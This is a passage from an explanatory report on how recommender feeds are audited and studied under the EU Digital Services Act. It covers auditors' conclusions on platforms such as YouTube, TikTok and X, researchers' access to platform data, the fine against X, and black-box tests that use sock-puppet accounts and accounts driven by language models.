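| TikTok | KPMG | Found that the options altered the recommender, but could not establish this for the whole period |

EY audited five of these six platforms and tested the same legal duty to very different depths, so differences between audit firms do not explain all of the variation. EY used nearly identical wording for Facebook and Instagram, although they are separate services with different users.

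The YouTube test was EY's most informative. EY concluded that the options "influence" the main parameters but did not say by how much. Mozilla had found that one of YouTube's feedback buttons was more than three times as effective as another, yet an auditor could truthfully have written that both influenced the feed.

EY also read the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender, which outsiders cannot do, and found that the main parameters matched those on Google's public website. This is evidence that a public statement agreed with the implementation, though the report gives few details. But EY said it offered no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls this a white flag, and found similar statements by KPMG for TikTok and Deloitte for LinkedIn. A more charitable reading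 is that EY meant only that it had audited compliance with particular articles, and had looked at the algorithms as far as that required. On either reading, a positive conclusion on Article 27 does not establish that the feed works as the platform describes.

### Admitted limits and confident conclusions

Solarova and her co-authors noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its tests, while more confident claims with little visible support passed. YouTube received a positive conclusion after EY wrote that it distinguishes minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure or a method. The law limits the advertising that platforms may show to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's services also received a positive conclusion, although their auditor took this to mean the age that users had stated themselves.

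If this pattern is general, it discourages auditors from being frank about what they could not test, because frankness produces worse results for their clients. But the evidence comes from only two audit firms and three companies, and TikTok may have earned some of its bad marks. According to Chapman's tables, KPMG did additional tests on TikTok's description of its main parameters because of non-compliance. EY may also have had figures that it gave only to the regulators.

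KPMG's negative conclusion on TikTok also does not fit the reason it published. Under the delegated regulation, a negative conclusion means the auditor is confident that the platform broke the rule. KPMG's reason was that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommender, and when an auditor lacks evidence, the regulation provides for an explanation instead of a verdict. KPMG could reasonably reply that a platform ought to keep records showing whether its options worked, and that failing to do so is itself a fault. But readers need to know whether a negative conclusion means the auditor found a breach or lacked evidence.

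### One test and a year of changes

KPMG had difficulty because TikTok's recommender changed during the audit period. An approval step in an accounting department that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody alters it, so a few checks can support a conclusion about a whole year. For a recommender, a few checks may not be enough, even if nobody alters the control being checked.

Suppose a platform offers an option to see less politics, which halves the score of every political post. At a reply weight of 15, the political argument from the first section scores 0.29 and the holiday photo 0.23. When an auditor turns the option on, the argument drops to about 0.15 and the photo moves to the top. Over the next few months, retraining raises the model's estimate of the chance that this user will reply to the argument from 3% to 4.5%. The argument now scores 0.515, or 0.26 after halving,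 so it ranks above the photo again with the option still on. The option's code still halves the score, so inspecting the code would find nothing wrong.

Auditors can also miss faults introduced by new launches. According to Chapman's tables, EY looked at "a sample change" to a recommender system for Facebook. If a platform made 500 launches in a year, roughly Instagram's pace, and ten of them broke an option, an auditor who examined 25 at random would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

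A reliable internal control would help here because it would apply to all 500 launches. But KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the first two rounds of audits, found no platform whose recommender controls were mature enough for auditors to rely solely on them.

*Beyond the Checkbox* concludes that traditional auditing cannot overcome this limit, and proposes adding automated tests that simulate users over weeks or months. The proposal is sensible, but the conclusion seems too strong. The delegated regulation already requires audits to cover the whole period, and auditors have the right to study logs. With records of what users saw each month, an auditor could check whether the option to see less politics kept working. The first-round reports mostly show that auditors did not work this way, which does not establish that they could not.

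### The second round and X's new auditor

Platforms published the second round of reports in late November and early December 2025. In KPMG's analysis of 23 services, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. For the rules on recommender systems, the negative share fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the rule, to zero.

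It is hard to know how much of this improvement reflects changes in the feeds themselves. Platforms had a year to improve their documents, the group of audited services had changed, and KPMG, which itself audits under the DSA, has an interest in showing that the system is maturing. KPMG's description of the audit methods suggests that they changed less than the results did. Auditors still tested recommenders either directly or with a mixture of direct and control-based tests, and did not disclose their approach consistently. KPMG also reports that many platforms still disclose too little about how they weight their parameters, a problem their descriptions already had before the audits began.

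X changed auditors. Its first, FTI Consulting, planned to test the recommender directly but cut the tests back because, according to Chapman, the necessary experts were not available. FTI was still the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender's influence. It also objected that X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves borderline posts up but limits their spread, only as a safeguard and never as a possible source of risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI.

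X hired BDO for the following year's audit. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives positive conclusions on all the recommender rules in Articles 27 and 38. To check the public description of the main parameters, BDO asked staff about it, found a link to it in the terms of service, and judged that the text was plain and covered the required points. To check users' options, BDO looked at the home timeline and found the "For You" and "Following" tabs. None of the steps listed for this second check compares what the two tabs show. The redactions also make it unclear whether anyone compared the description with the ranking model.

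BDO reported finding no requests between August 2024 and June 2025 for X to explain its algorithms under Article 40(3). It still rated X "positive with comments" on this duty because X had a procedure ready. However, the Commission had demanded documentation about X's recommender in January 2025. BDO's finding can be correct if the Commission used a different power, such as Article 67, but someone who read only the audit would not suspect that X had faced such a demand.

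The audit period ended on 30 June, and the audit was completed on 1 September (X, 2025). According to Musk, X had just replaced the system BDO audited by the time the report was public.

### Duties under investigation

BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions because the Commission was investigating X over them. They include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, on which FTI had strongly criticised X. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases not to judge a duty that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, this left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without conclusions on systemic risks. For Facebook, Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY skipped.

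The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The argument about unseen evidence would apply to any audit, since an auditor can never rule out that someone else has better evidence, and reasonable assurance does not require certainty. EY even confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully. Under the delegated regulation, outside signs of trouble are also grounds for doubt, and doubt is a reason to do more testing. Holznagel thinks that opening an investigation should count as such a sign, which would mean that auditors have been doing the opposite of what the rules intend.

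The practice also makes the overall opinions hard to interpret. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the ten gaps, although it reached no negative conclusion on any duty. The delegated regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion, so X's "negative" means that the audit was incomplete. For Facebook and Instagram, according to KPMG's analysis, the same kind of gap led the auditor to give no overall opinion.

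### Discretion, dependence and "audit-washing"

The DSA does not define several terms that auditors must apply, and Chapman shows that interpretations differ. TikTok took the "main parameters" of a recommender to be "broad categories of signals", while Snap took them to be the "primary factors determining output". The audits of YouTube and X did not define the term. Options for controlling the feed must also be "directly and easily accessible". At Pinterest this meant a pop-up and one click, and at Snap it meant visible and available to all users. TikTok's definition of "easily accessible" is redacted.

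There is a good case for leaving auditors some discretion, because the duties are new, the platforms differ, and a detailed checklist might soon be out of date. *Beyond the Checkbox* accepts that too much standardisation would make audits rigid. Chapman wants shared definitions only for key terms. Holznagel regards differing interpretations as useful because auditors, companies and regulators can then develop a common standard by debating them.

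Many auditors relied on the platform's judgement instead of their own. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and BDO made X responsible for interpreting the rules and developing the benchmarks. The delegated regulation partly encourages this by requiring auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this provision can only apply to methods of measurement, because otherwise the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. His example is the feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, which campaign groups say does not stay selected. EY did not mention this as a problem, though a few days with a test account should have been enough to notice it.

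The public audit reports may be thin partly because Article 37 protects companies' confidential information. The complete versions may describe the tests much more fully, so the audits could be more useful to the Commission than they look. But redaction does not explain everything. BDO's public report mostly redacts whom it asked and which documents it read, and readers can still see that its work on recommenders consisted largely of asking questions, reading documents and looking at screens. Confidentiality also would not explain why EY gave no assurance on the algorithms.

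The most serious criticism of the audits, and the hardest to prove, is that auditors depend on their clients. Albert asks whether X's change of firm amounts to "audit capture", since X could expect BDO to stay silent where FTI had been critical. He also points out that the DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and that other EU rules make companies change theirs periodically to protect independence. Although one switch doesn't prove X's motive, it shows a weakness in the safeguards, which limit how long an auditor may stay but don't stop a platform from dropping a critical one after a single year.

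Before the first audits, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they do while neglecting their responsibilities. Platforms could hardly use the overall opinions this way, since 19 of the 23 in the second round were negative. But those opinions reveal little about feeds. Platforms most often failed to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content, with 43% of the conclusions on this requirement negative, while no platform failed on its recommender. The risk of audit-washing lies in those passes, which a company could cite as proof that its feed works as the company says.

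Meßmer and Degeling proposed that auditors start with a concrete harm and form a testable hypothesis about it, for example that a timeline shows a young adult in crisis too much content about self-harm. The auditors would then choose how to measure this, such as by examining the code, tracking the spread of particular posts or surveying users. Auditors already have the access rights needed for such a test.

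## Researchers' access to platform data

For most of the history of social media, academic researchers had no right to the data they needed for tests like the one Meßmer and Degeling proposed. *Open Sesame?*, by Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, describes two decades in which researchers scraped web pages (copied them automatically), bought data from opaque brokers or relied on knowing someone inside a company. Access became even harder when Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, and X began charging heavily for access to its API. Article 40 of the DSA now gives researchers one legal route to data that is already public on a platform and another to data that is not.

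### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as posts and comments. Researchers apply to the platform, which vets them itself. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they may work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

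Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they become "vetted researchers". They must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can study systemic risks and a platform's measures against them. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act setting out the detailed procedure came into force. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that researchers outside the EU can also apply if they study risks within it.

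Both routes apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Researchers can learn little about recommenders from public data. A view count shows that a million people saw a video, but not who they were, what else the platform could have shown them, or how many found it through a search. Most of the data an outsider would need to study a feed falls under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act.

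### One application, from catalogue to refusal

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give a frank account of one of the first applications for access to non-public data. Their team, a legal scholar and two computer scientists at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencer marketing and live streams had amplified candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election.

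Researchers are supposed to start an application from the platform's data catalogue, an inventory of its datasets and their structure. The catalogue should include data on the risks the platform has identified in its own assessments. It does not have to be complete, and researchers may request data it does not list. The Dutch team asked for posts from certain accounts and under certain hashtags, which were public but hard to obtain through TikTok's API. They also asked for non-public data, including reshares that TikTok tracks outside its app, posts that users had reported, and internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

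They filed on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's application portal became available, and chose to apply through the Dutch regulator, which could only give a non-binding opinion. The regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base decides, and has 80 working days to do so. For TikTok and most other very large platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions: affiliation, independence, disclosed funding, data security, necessity and proportionality, a purpose connected to systemic risk, and publication of the results free of charge. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator found that a research team had failed five of these. The researchers had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also said too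 little about their independence, their security measures, why they needed the data and periods they requested, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome could be challenged in court, and they had filed before the regulators published most of their guidance. The application never reached the stage of a formal request to TikTok, although Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a copy of a July 2026 WIRED story, attributes the refusal to TikTok.

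### What follows an approval

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data and the conditions of access. It also publishes an overview of the request on the portal. The researchers don't negotiate with the platform over whether they may have the data.

Under Article 40(5), the platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The platform can also ask for mediation, but the regulator may decline to take part and is not bound by the result.

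Klinger and her co-authors write that platforms "cannot simply say no". There may be one exception. The Irish law firm Matheson writes on Mondaq that a platform which believes the researcher is entitled to no data at all may need to appeal against the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits.

The regulator also decides how the researchers will work with the data. The platform may send them less sensitive data directly. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system on which researchers can analyse the data without the platform sending it to them. Either the platform or a third party can operate it. Platforms may not restrict the researchers' software, or set deletion deadlines that are not in the regulator's conditions. These arrangements protect the data from misuse, but they do not guarantee that the platform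 has supplied all of it.

### What researchers could request about a feed

The preamble of the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, including records of the content individual users were exposed to, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. The table lists what these and some related requests could show.

| Possible request | Level it reaches | What it would leave open |
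|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs: which posts each user was shown, and when | Operating behaviour | Why the system chose those posts |
| Ranking scores and predicted reactions for each candidate | Implemented behaviour, for the logged requests | How the model arrived at its predictions |
| Results of A/B tests | Operating behaviour, including causes | Effects of versions the company never tried |
| Launch decisions and internal guidelines | Intended behaviour | Whether the system carried them out |
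| Codebooks, changelogs and descriptions of the architecture | Stated behaviour, mostly about implementation | Whether they match the running system |
| Source code and settings | Implemented behaviour | Whether this code served the feed |

Ranking scores could be especially revealing. In the example from the first section, an exposure log would show only that the user saw the political argument above the holiday photo. Suppose the log also contained the predicted reactions and final score for each post (0.29 for the argument and 0.23 for the photo), and the same for a third post. If the score is a plain weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and "see less" reactions, the researcher could usually solve for all three weights, including the reply weight of 15, without reading any code.

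It is less certain that every item in the table counts as "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and argues that platforms use this omission to limit its meaning to predefined, aggregated and anonymised datasets. Under that narrower definition, researchers might get the average effect of an A/B test but not individual exposure histories, and source code would be even harder to obtain.

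### The data stand-off

Researchers must describe the data they want precisely enough for a regulator to judge that they need it and are not asking for too much. But platforms know what data they have and researchers do not, as Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore have to specify data without being able to check that it exists, and the platform has little reason to help them.

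Suppose a researcher asks TikTok for the predicted probability of a "Not interested" press for every video in a sample of feeds. TikTok may store those predictions, discard them right after using them, or never have computed them in that form. If it replies that it has no such data, the researcher cannot tell whether this is true. The regulator is supposed to have enough information to check whether the data exists and, if the platform lacks access to it, whether that lack of access is permanent, but much of that information would have to come from the platform.

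Data catalogues should have prevented this problem, but they are underdeveloped and highly superficial so far, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports a September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller advised researchers to imagine what platforms probably do with their data and to look beyond what APIs offer. Platforms should also give vetted researchers codebooks, changelogs and descriptions of the architecture. These would be very useful for writing a precise request, but researchers receive them only with the data, after the regulator has approved the request.

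Requiring researchers to make precise requests is still reasonable, because a request for "everything about recommendations" could expose the viewing habits of millions of people when data on a few thousand would answer the question. A platform's knowledge of its own systems can also be incomplete. Meta, for example, once lost track of its models in production.

Other disclosures can reduce the guesswork. TikTok's 2025 risk report names the "dispersion" models that are supposed to break up runs of similar videos, so researchers can ask for tests of those models. Regulators could also approve a request for documentation alone, then a second request for the data it describes. This would take longer, but it would expose no personal data until the researchers knew what to ask for.

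### Forty-nine applications for non-public data

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media platforms, and the topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission gave no number of refusals. One of its officials said that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, regulators had still not approved any applications, so the vetted route produced no findings about any feed in its first ten months.

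Regulators often question applicants several times before considering approval, and one Irish authority must decide most cases. Universities must also involve lawyers, data protection officers and security staff, few of whom know the procedure. Researchers must disclose their funding when they apply, but funders often want to know that the data will be available before they commit money. Pierri and colleagues expect this conflict to be hardest on early-career and independent researchers.

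### Access to public data

The route to public data has been open for longer, and many researchers have used it successfully. Klinger and colleagues report acceptance rates that TikTok and YouTube disclosed, and waiting times that researchers reported to the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project that monitors access under Article 40. The July figures in the table come from the same project, as reported in the WIRED story.

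| | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted, second half of 2024 | 34% | 33% | – |
| Applications accepted, first half of 2025 | 76% | 61% | – |
| Average wait for a decision | 32 days (13 cases) | 13 days (3 cases) | 69 days (17 cases) |
| Tracked applications, July 2026 | 11 of 13 approved | – | 11 of 23 rejected |

By July the project had tracked 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. Researchers report their cases voluntarily, so the sample is small and probably unrepresentative. LK Seiling, who coordinates the project, thinks the true rejection rate is higher. In a March talk, Seiling and Sophia Graf said X had rejected about three quarters of the applications they knew of. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports their finding that some platforms refused applications on grounds the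 DSA does not allow.

Researchers can establish a right to platform data by suing, but the election they want to study may be over before the case is decided. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit based in Berlin, and the Society for Civil Rights applied to X in April 2024 for data on political discussion before Germany's next federal election. X refused in November, and Democracy Reporting International sued in February 2025, the month of the vote. The court ruled that X should have granted access. X then denied access for research on Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the researchers should have sued in Ireland, where X is based, but they won on appeal.

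### The X fine and the findings on Meta and TikTok

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of this to X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The rest concerned X's advertising repository and its blue checkmark.

The Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set tight limits on the amount and duration of access, and used its terms of service to forbid researchers from collecting public data themselves. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* summarises the principles behind these findings. Platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract.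 The reasoning became public on 28 January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee posted an inconsistently redacted copy of the decision on X and presented it as evidence of censorship (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

X appealed in February and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial". It also had to submit a plan to correct the breaches. The European Board for Digital Services judged the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points that X must consider. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's commitments to screen applications faster and better, provide public data free of charge, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping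 it. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate", which leaves it some discretion over how much to provide. Its commitment on scraping removes a contractual ban, but X could still block researchers' software by technical means.

The case against Meta and TikTok is less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as DW reported. It suspected that burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In May 2026, when the Commission summarised its enforcement of researcher access, it mentioned only one non-compliance decision, the one against X. TikTok considers its tools compliant but says it "would welcome further public guidance". Meta says its tools are its most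 comprehensive to date and that CrowdTangle covered only a fraction of its public data.

### What the research interfaces leave out

The Meta Content Library and its API let approved researchers search public posts on Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels. TikTok's Research API provides data on videos, comments and followers. It allows 1,000 requests a day, enough to collect up to 100,000 video and comment records. TikTok says that more than 1,500 research teams have received access to its tools.

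Bekavac and Palmieri describe a direct test of both interfaces, which *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) reports in full. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, the researchers ran sock-puppet accounts on Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed. They recorded every post the accounts received and all the information the platform sent with it. They then requested the same posts through the official research interfaces.

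On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were unavailable because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. The Instagram and TikTok interfaces can both take up to four days to add new content, so researchers never get live streams or Stories, which disappear after 24 hours. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

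Missing videos can distort even a simple count. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommended videos are political, and that 40% of the political videos and 20% of the others later disappear. A researcher who queries the interface afterwards will find 60 political videos among 780, or 7.7% instead of 10%. The videos that disappear are also likely to include the most harmful ones, and some had millions of views before they disappeared.

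The remaining posts came with much less information than the platforms' websites send to a user's browser. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of 186 parameters, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236 for an Instagram post. The missing fields included moderation labels and flags for posts that the platform had ranked lower or made harder to share. Such flags are evidence of implemented behaviour. With these flags for Facebook in late 2021, researchers might have noticed that posts marked for demotion were gaining views.

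The test accounts were not a representative sample of users, so the percentages may differ for ordinary feeds, but the gaps are too large for a few unusual accounts to explain. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which combines a survey with interviews of 19 researchers, also found that researchers have significant difficulty obtaining social media data. Meta has changed its definition of publicly accessible content three times since launching its interface, which makes studies from different years harder to compare.

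### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Platforms object that the data is highly sensitive and that researchers may handle it carelessly. They can cite the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

The objection is weak for public data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so the data can hardly be too sensitive for researchers whom X has screened. This argument doesn't apply to non-public data such as exposure logs, which no platform sells through a public API and which could reveal what a depressed teenager watched and when. The law protects such data through vetting, limits on the amount of data, and secure environments.

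Trade secrets are a real concern too, since a researcher with enough logged scores could work out a platform's ranking weights. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial interests may justify stricter conditions of access but should not automatically justify a refusal. Keeping weights secret also became harder to justify after X published its own in August 2026. Platforms also want to stop rival AI companies from training models on their data, according to Pierri and colleagues. Researchers who have no commercial interests and work in a secure environment pose little risk of this.

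The safeguards can make research harder to verify. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that if only the approved team may see the data, other researchers cannot check its findings, and reviewers may have to take them on trust. They suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

Some platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they would prefer to test researchers' hypotheses themselves. This would protect users' privacy well but give the platforms control of the experiments. Meta's collaboration with about two dozen academics around the 2020 US election shows the danger of that control. A later independent study found that the research did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm during the experiment, and so made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. The kind of changelog that platforms must now give vetted researchers might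 have exposed those changes.

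## Testing a feed from outside with accounts and volunteers

Researchers who cannot get a platform's records can still examine what its feed shows. In a black-box test, they control part of the input, such as the videos an account watches or the age on its profile, and record the posts that come back, without seeing how the system chose them. They do not need the platform's help, but the platform can change the feed during the test without telling them.

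All of these tests observe operating behaviour. They differ in what they hold fixed, and therefore in what can bias them.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it measures | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted sock puppets | The rules an account follows | What the feed serves to such an account | Unnatural behaviour, new accounts, bot detection |
| Accounts driven by a language model | The instructions the model follows | The same, with a reaction to each post | The model's own habits, new accounts, bot detection |
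| Data donated by users | Nothing | What real people saw | Who volunteers, gaps in the records |
| Volunteers assigned to a feed setting | The average make-up of each group, through random assignment | Feed content, opinions and behaviour | Dropouts, people who switch back |
| Browser tools that reorder a feed | The same, plus the posts the platform sends | How people react to a different order | Phone use, the limited stock of posts |

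### The amplification ratio

Many of these tests compare an algorithmic feed with another feed, often a chronological one. The amplification ratio is the rate of a kind of content in the algorithmic feed divided by its rate in the comparison feed. A ratio of 1 means that the content is equally common in both feeds.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from both of X's feeds in 2023. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, so their amplification ratio was 17.1 / 14.6 = 1.17. The ratio was 33.0 / 32.0 = 1.03 for liberal posts and 11.3 / 26.7 = 0.42 for posts by news organisations. Some studies subtract 1 from the ratio and report a percentage, which would be 17% for conservative posts.

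The ratio can mislead when the content is rare. Among the political posts shown to Democrats in the same study, 9.3% were conservative in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, a ratio of 1.72. For Republicans and independents the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%, a ratio of 1.03. The algorithm added about four conservative posts per hundred political posts for Democrats and about two for the others, a much smaller difference between the groups than the ratios suggest.

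The result also depends on the comparison feed. X's chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, while the algorithmic feed also includes posts from other accounts. The ratio therefore reflects everything that changes when a user switches feeds, including both the ranking and the wider choice of posts.

### Scripted accounts

A scripted sock puppet follows rules that researchers write in advance, such as watching every video on a given list to the end. Because many accounts can follow the same rules, researchers can vary one thing and see whether the feed changes.

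*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent example on TikTok, a test that ran for 27 weeks before and just after the election. The researchers created 21 accounts each week. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts watched up to 400 Democratic videos on their first day and three watched up to 400 Republican ones. Three neutral accounts in Georgia skipped this stage. All the accounts then spent six days watching the For You feed in batches of ten videos, with an hour's pause between batches.

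Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing party. The body of the preprint gives 11.5% and 8.0%. The pattern appeared in all three states, and differences in likes, views or follower counts did not explain it. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

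The test compares two kinds of account, so it is fair only if their training videos were equivalent apart from their politics, and they may not have been. Ibrahim and colleagues report that "#trump" and "#donaldtrump" were among the six hashtags Democratic channels used most. If TikTok matched accounts to subjects more than to opinions, an account trained on criticism of Trump would receive more videos about him, including some by his supporters. That could produce part of the asymmetry, and controlling for likes and followers would not remove it.

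The labels may also introduce error. The team used a vote among three language models to label each video's politics from its English transcript, but only 22.8% of the distinct videos had such a transcript. A large sample of videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix, which makes this less of a worry.

Watching may also be too weak a signal. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found in a pilot that passively watching many partisan election videos did not make its accounts' feeds meaningfully political. The study then changed the training and checked each account's feed before using the account. Without such a check, a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the platform had not yet adjusted its recommendations to the interests the account was meant to have.

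Scripted accounts can search as well as watch. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes accounts with declared ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Each account scrolls, searches and scrolls again, so the researchers can compare its feed before and after the search. They collected 36,971 videos this way.

Bots alone cannot show whether an audit's results apply to people. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) points out that bots are much easier to run in a desktop browser than in a mobile app, although most people use the app and the recommender may work differently there.

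### Accounts driven by language models

Auditors can use a language model to choose how a test account responds to posts it has never seen, which is often impossible with a fixed list of hashtags. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes this method for TikTok. A program transcribes each video's soundtrack, and GPT-4.1 uses the transcript and the description to label the video's topic and, where relevant, its stance. If the label matches the account's assigned interest, the account watches the whole video, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise, it skips the video.

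The language model in this design only labels videos, and a simple rule determines the action. The labelling has to be fast, because many videos last 10 to 15 seconds and TikTok may count a delay as interest. On 350 test videos, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the topic.

Accounts with an interest in a polarising topic soon received more of what they liked, though the effect differed by subject. TikTok reinforced an interest in US politics, but with misinformation themes such as the flat earth it tended to steer accounts towards the neutral topic, cooking. A single figure for how strongly TikTok personalises would not have shown this difference.

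KInIT's researchers also tested whether TikTok targets minors with advertising, which the DSA forbids when it relies on profiling. According to KInIT, labelled ads shown to minors did not follow their interests, but influencer promotions did, most strongly where the creator had not disclosed the payment. Its paper, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), warns that behavioural audits may be hard to reproduce and soon out of date. This audit used only eight accounts, a minor and an adult for each of four topics, so unexpected drift in one or two feeds can decide a result. The team had to drop politics because both accounts had drifted into AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistan, which the classifier and even the human annotators struggled to label.

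### One behaviour, several profiles

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, let the language model choose the actions too. They wanted to separate how a platform responds to who a user appears to be from how it responds to what the user does, which outside tests usually mix up. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old get different feeds, the platform may be using their ages, or it may be responding to differences in which posts they click on.

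The formal target is

Δ(*s*₁, *s*₀) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, *π*]

Here *Y* is a property of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, *S* is an attribute the platform can see or infer, such as age, and the policy *π* is the rule by which the account reacts to posts. Both terms contain the same *π*, so any difference must start with *S*. In an ordinary comparison of young and old users, *π* also differs between the terms. The design fixes the rule but not the clicks, because two accounts that receive different posts will soon have different histories. The measured difference therefore includes the feedback loop that *S* sets off.

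To build the policies, the team drew up 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, from US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American political attitudes. Each persona became a fixed prompt for GPT-4o, which read every post and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The prompt also included an instruction to respond actively to at least one in every five posts.

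Each persona had 80 planned accounts in four groups of 20. One group matched the persona's profile, and each of the other three changed one attribute. The birth date given at registration set the account's age, the display name indicated its gender, and the internet address set its location. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, with four daily sessions on the "For You" feed and four on the chronological "Following" feed.

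Morosini and colleagues ran 826 of the 1,120 agents they describe deploying. They report in their appendix that the other 294 accounts failed verification at registration. The 826 accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures, each a post shown to an account. The table gives the amplification ratio minus 1. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

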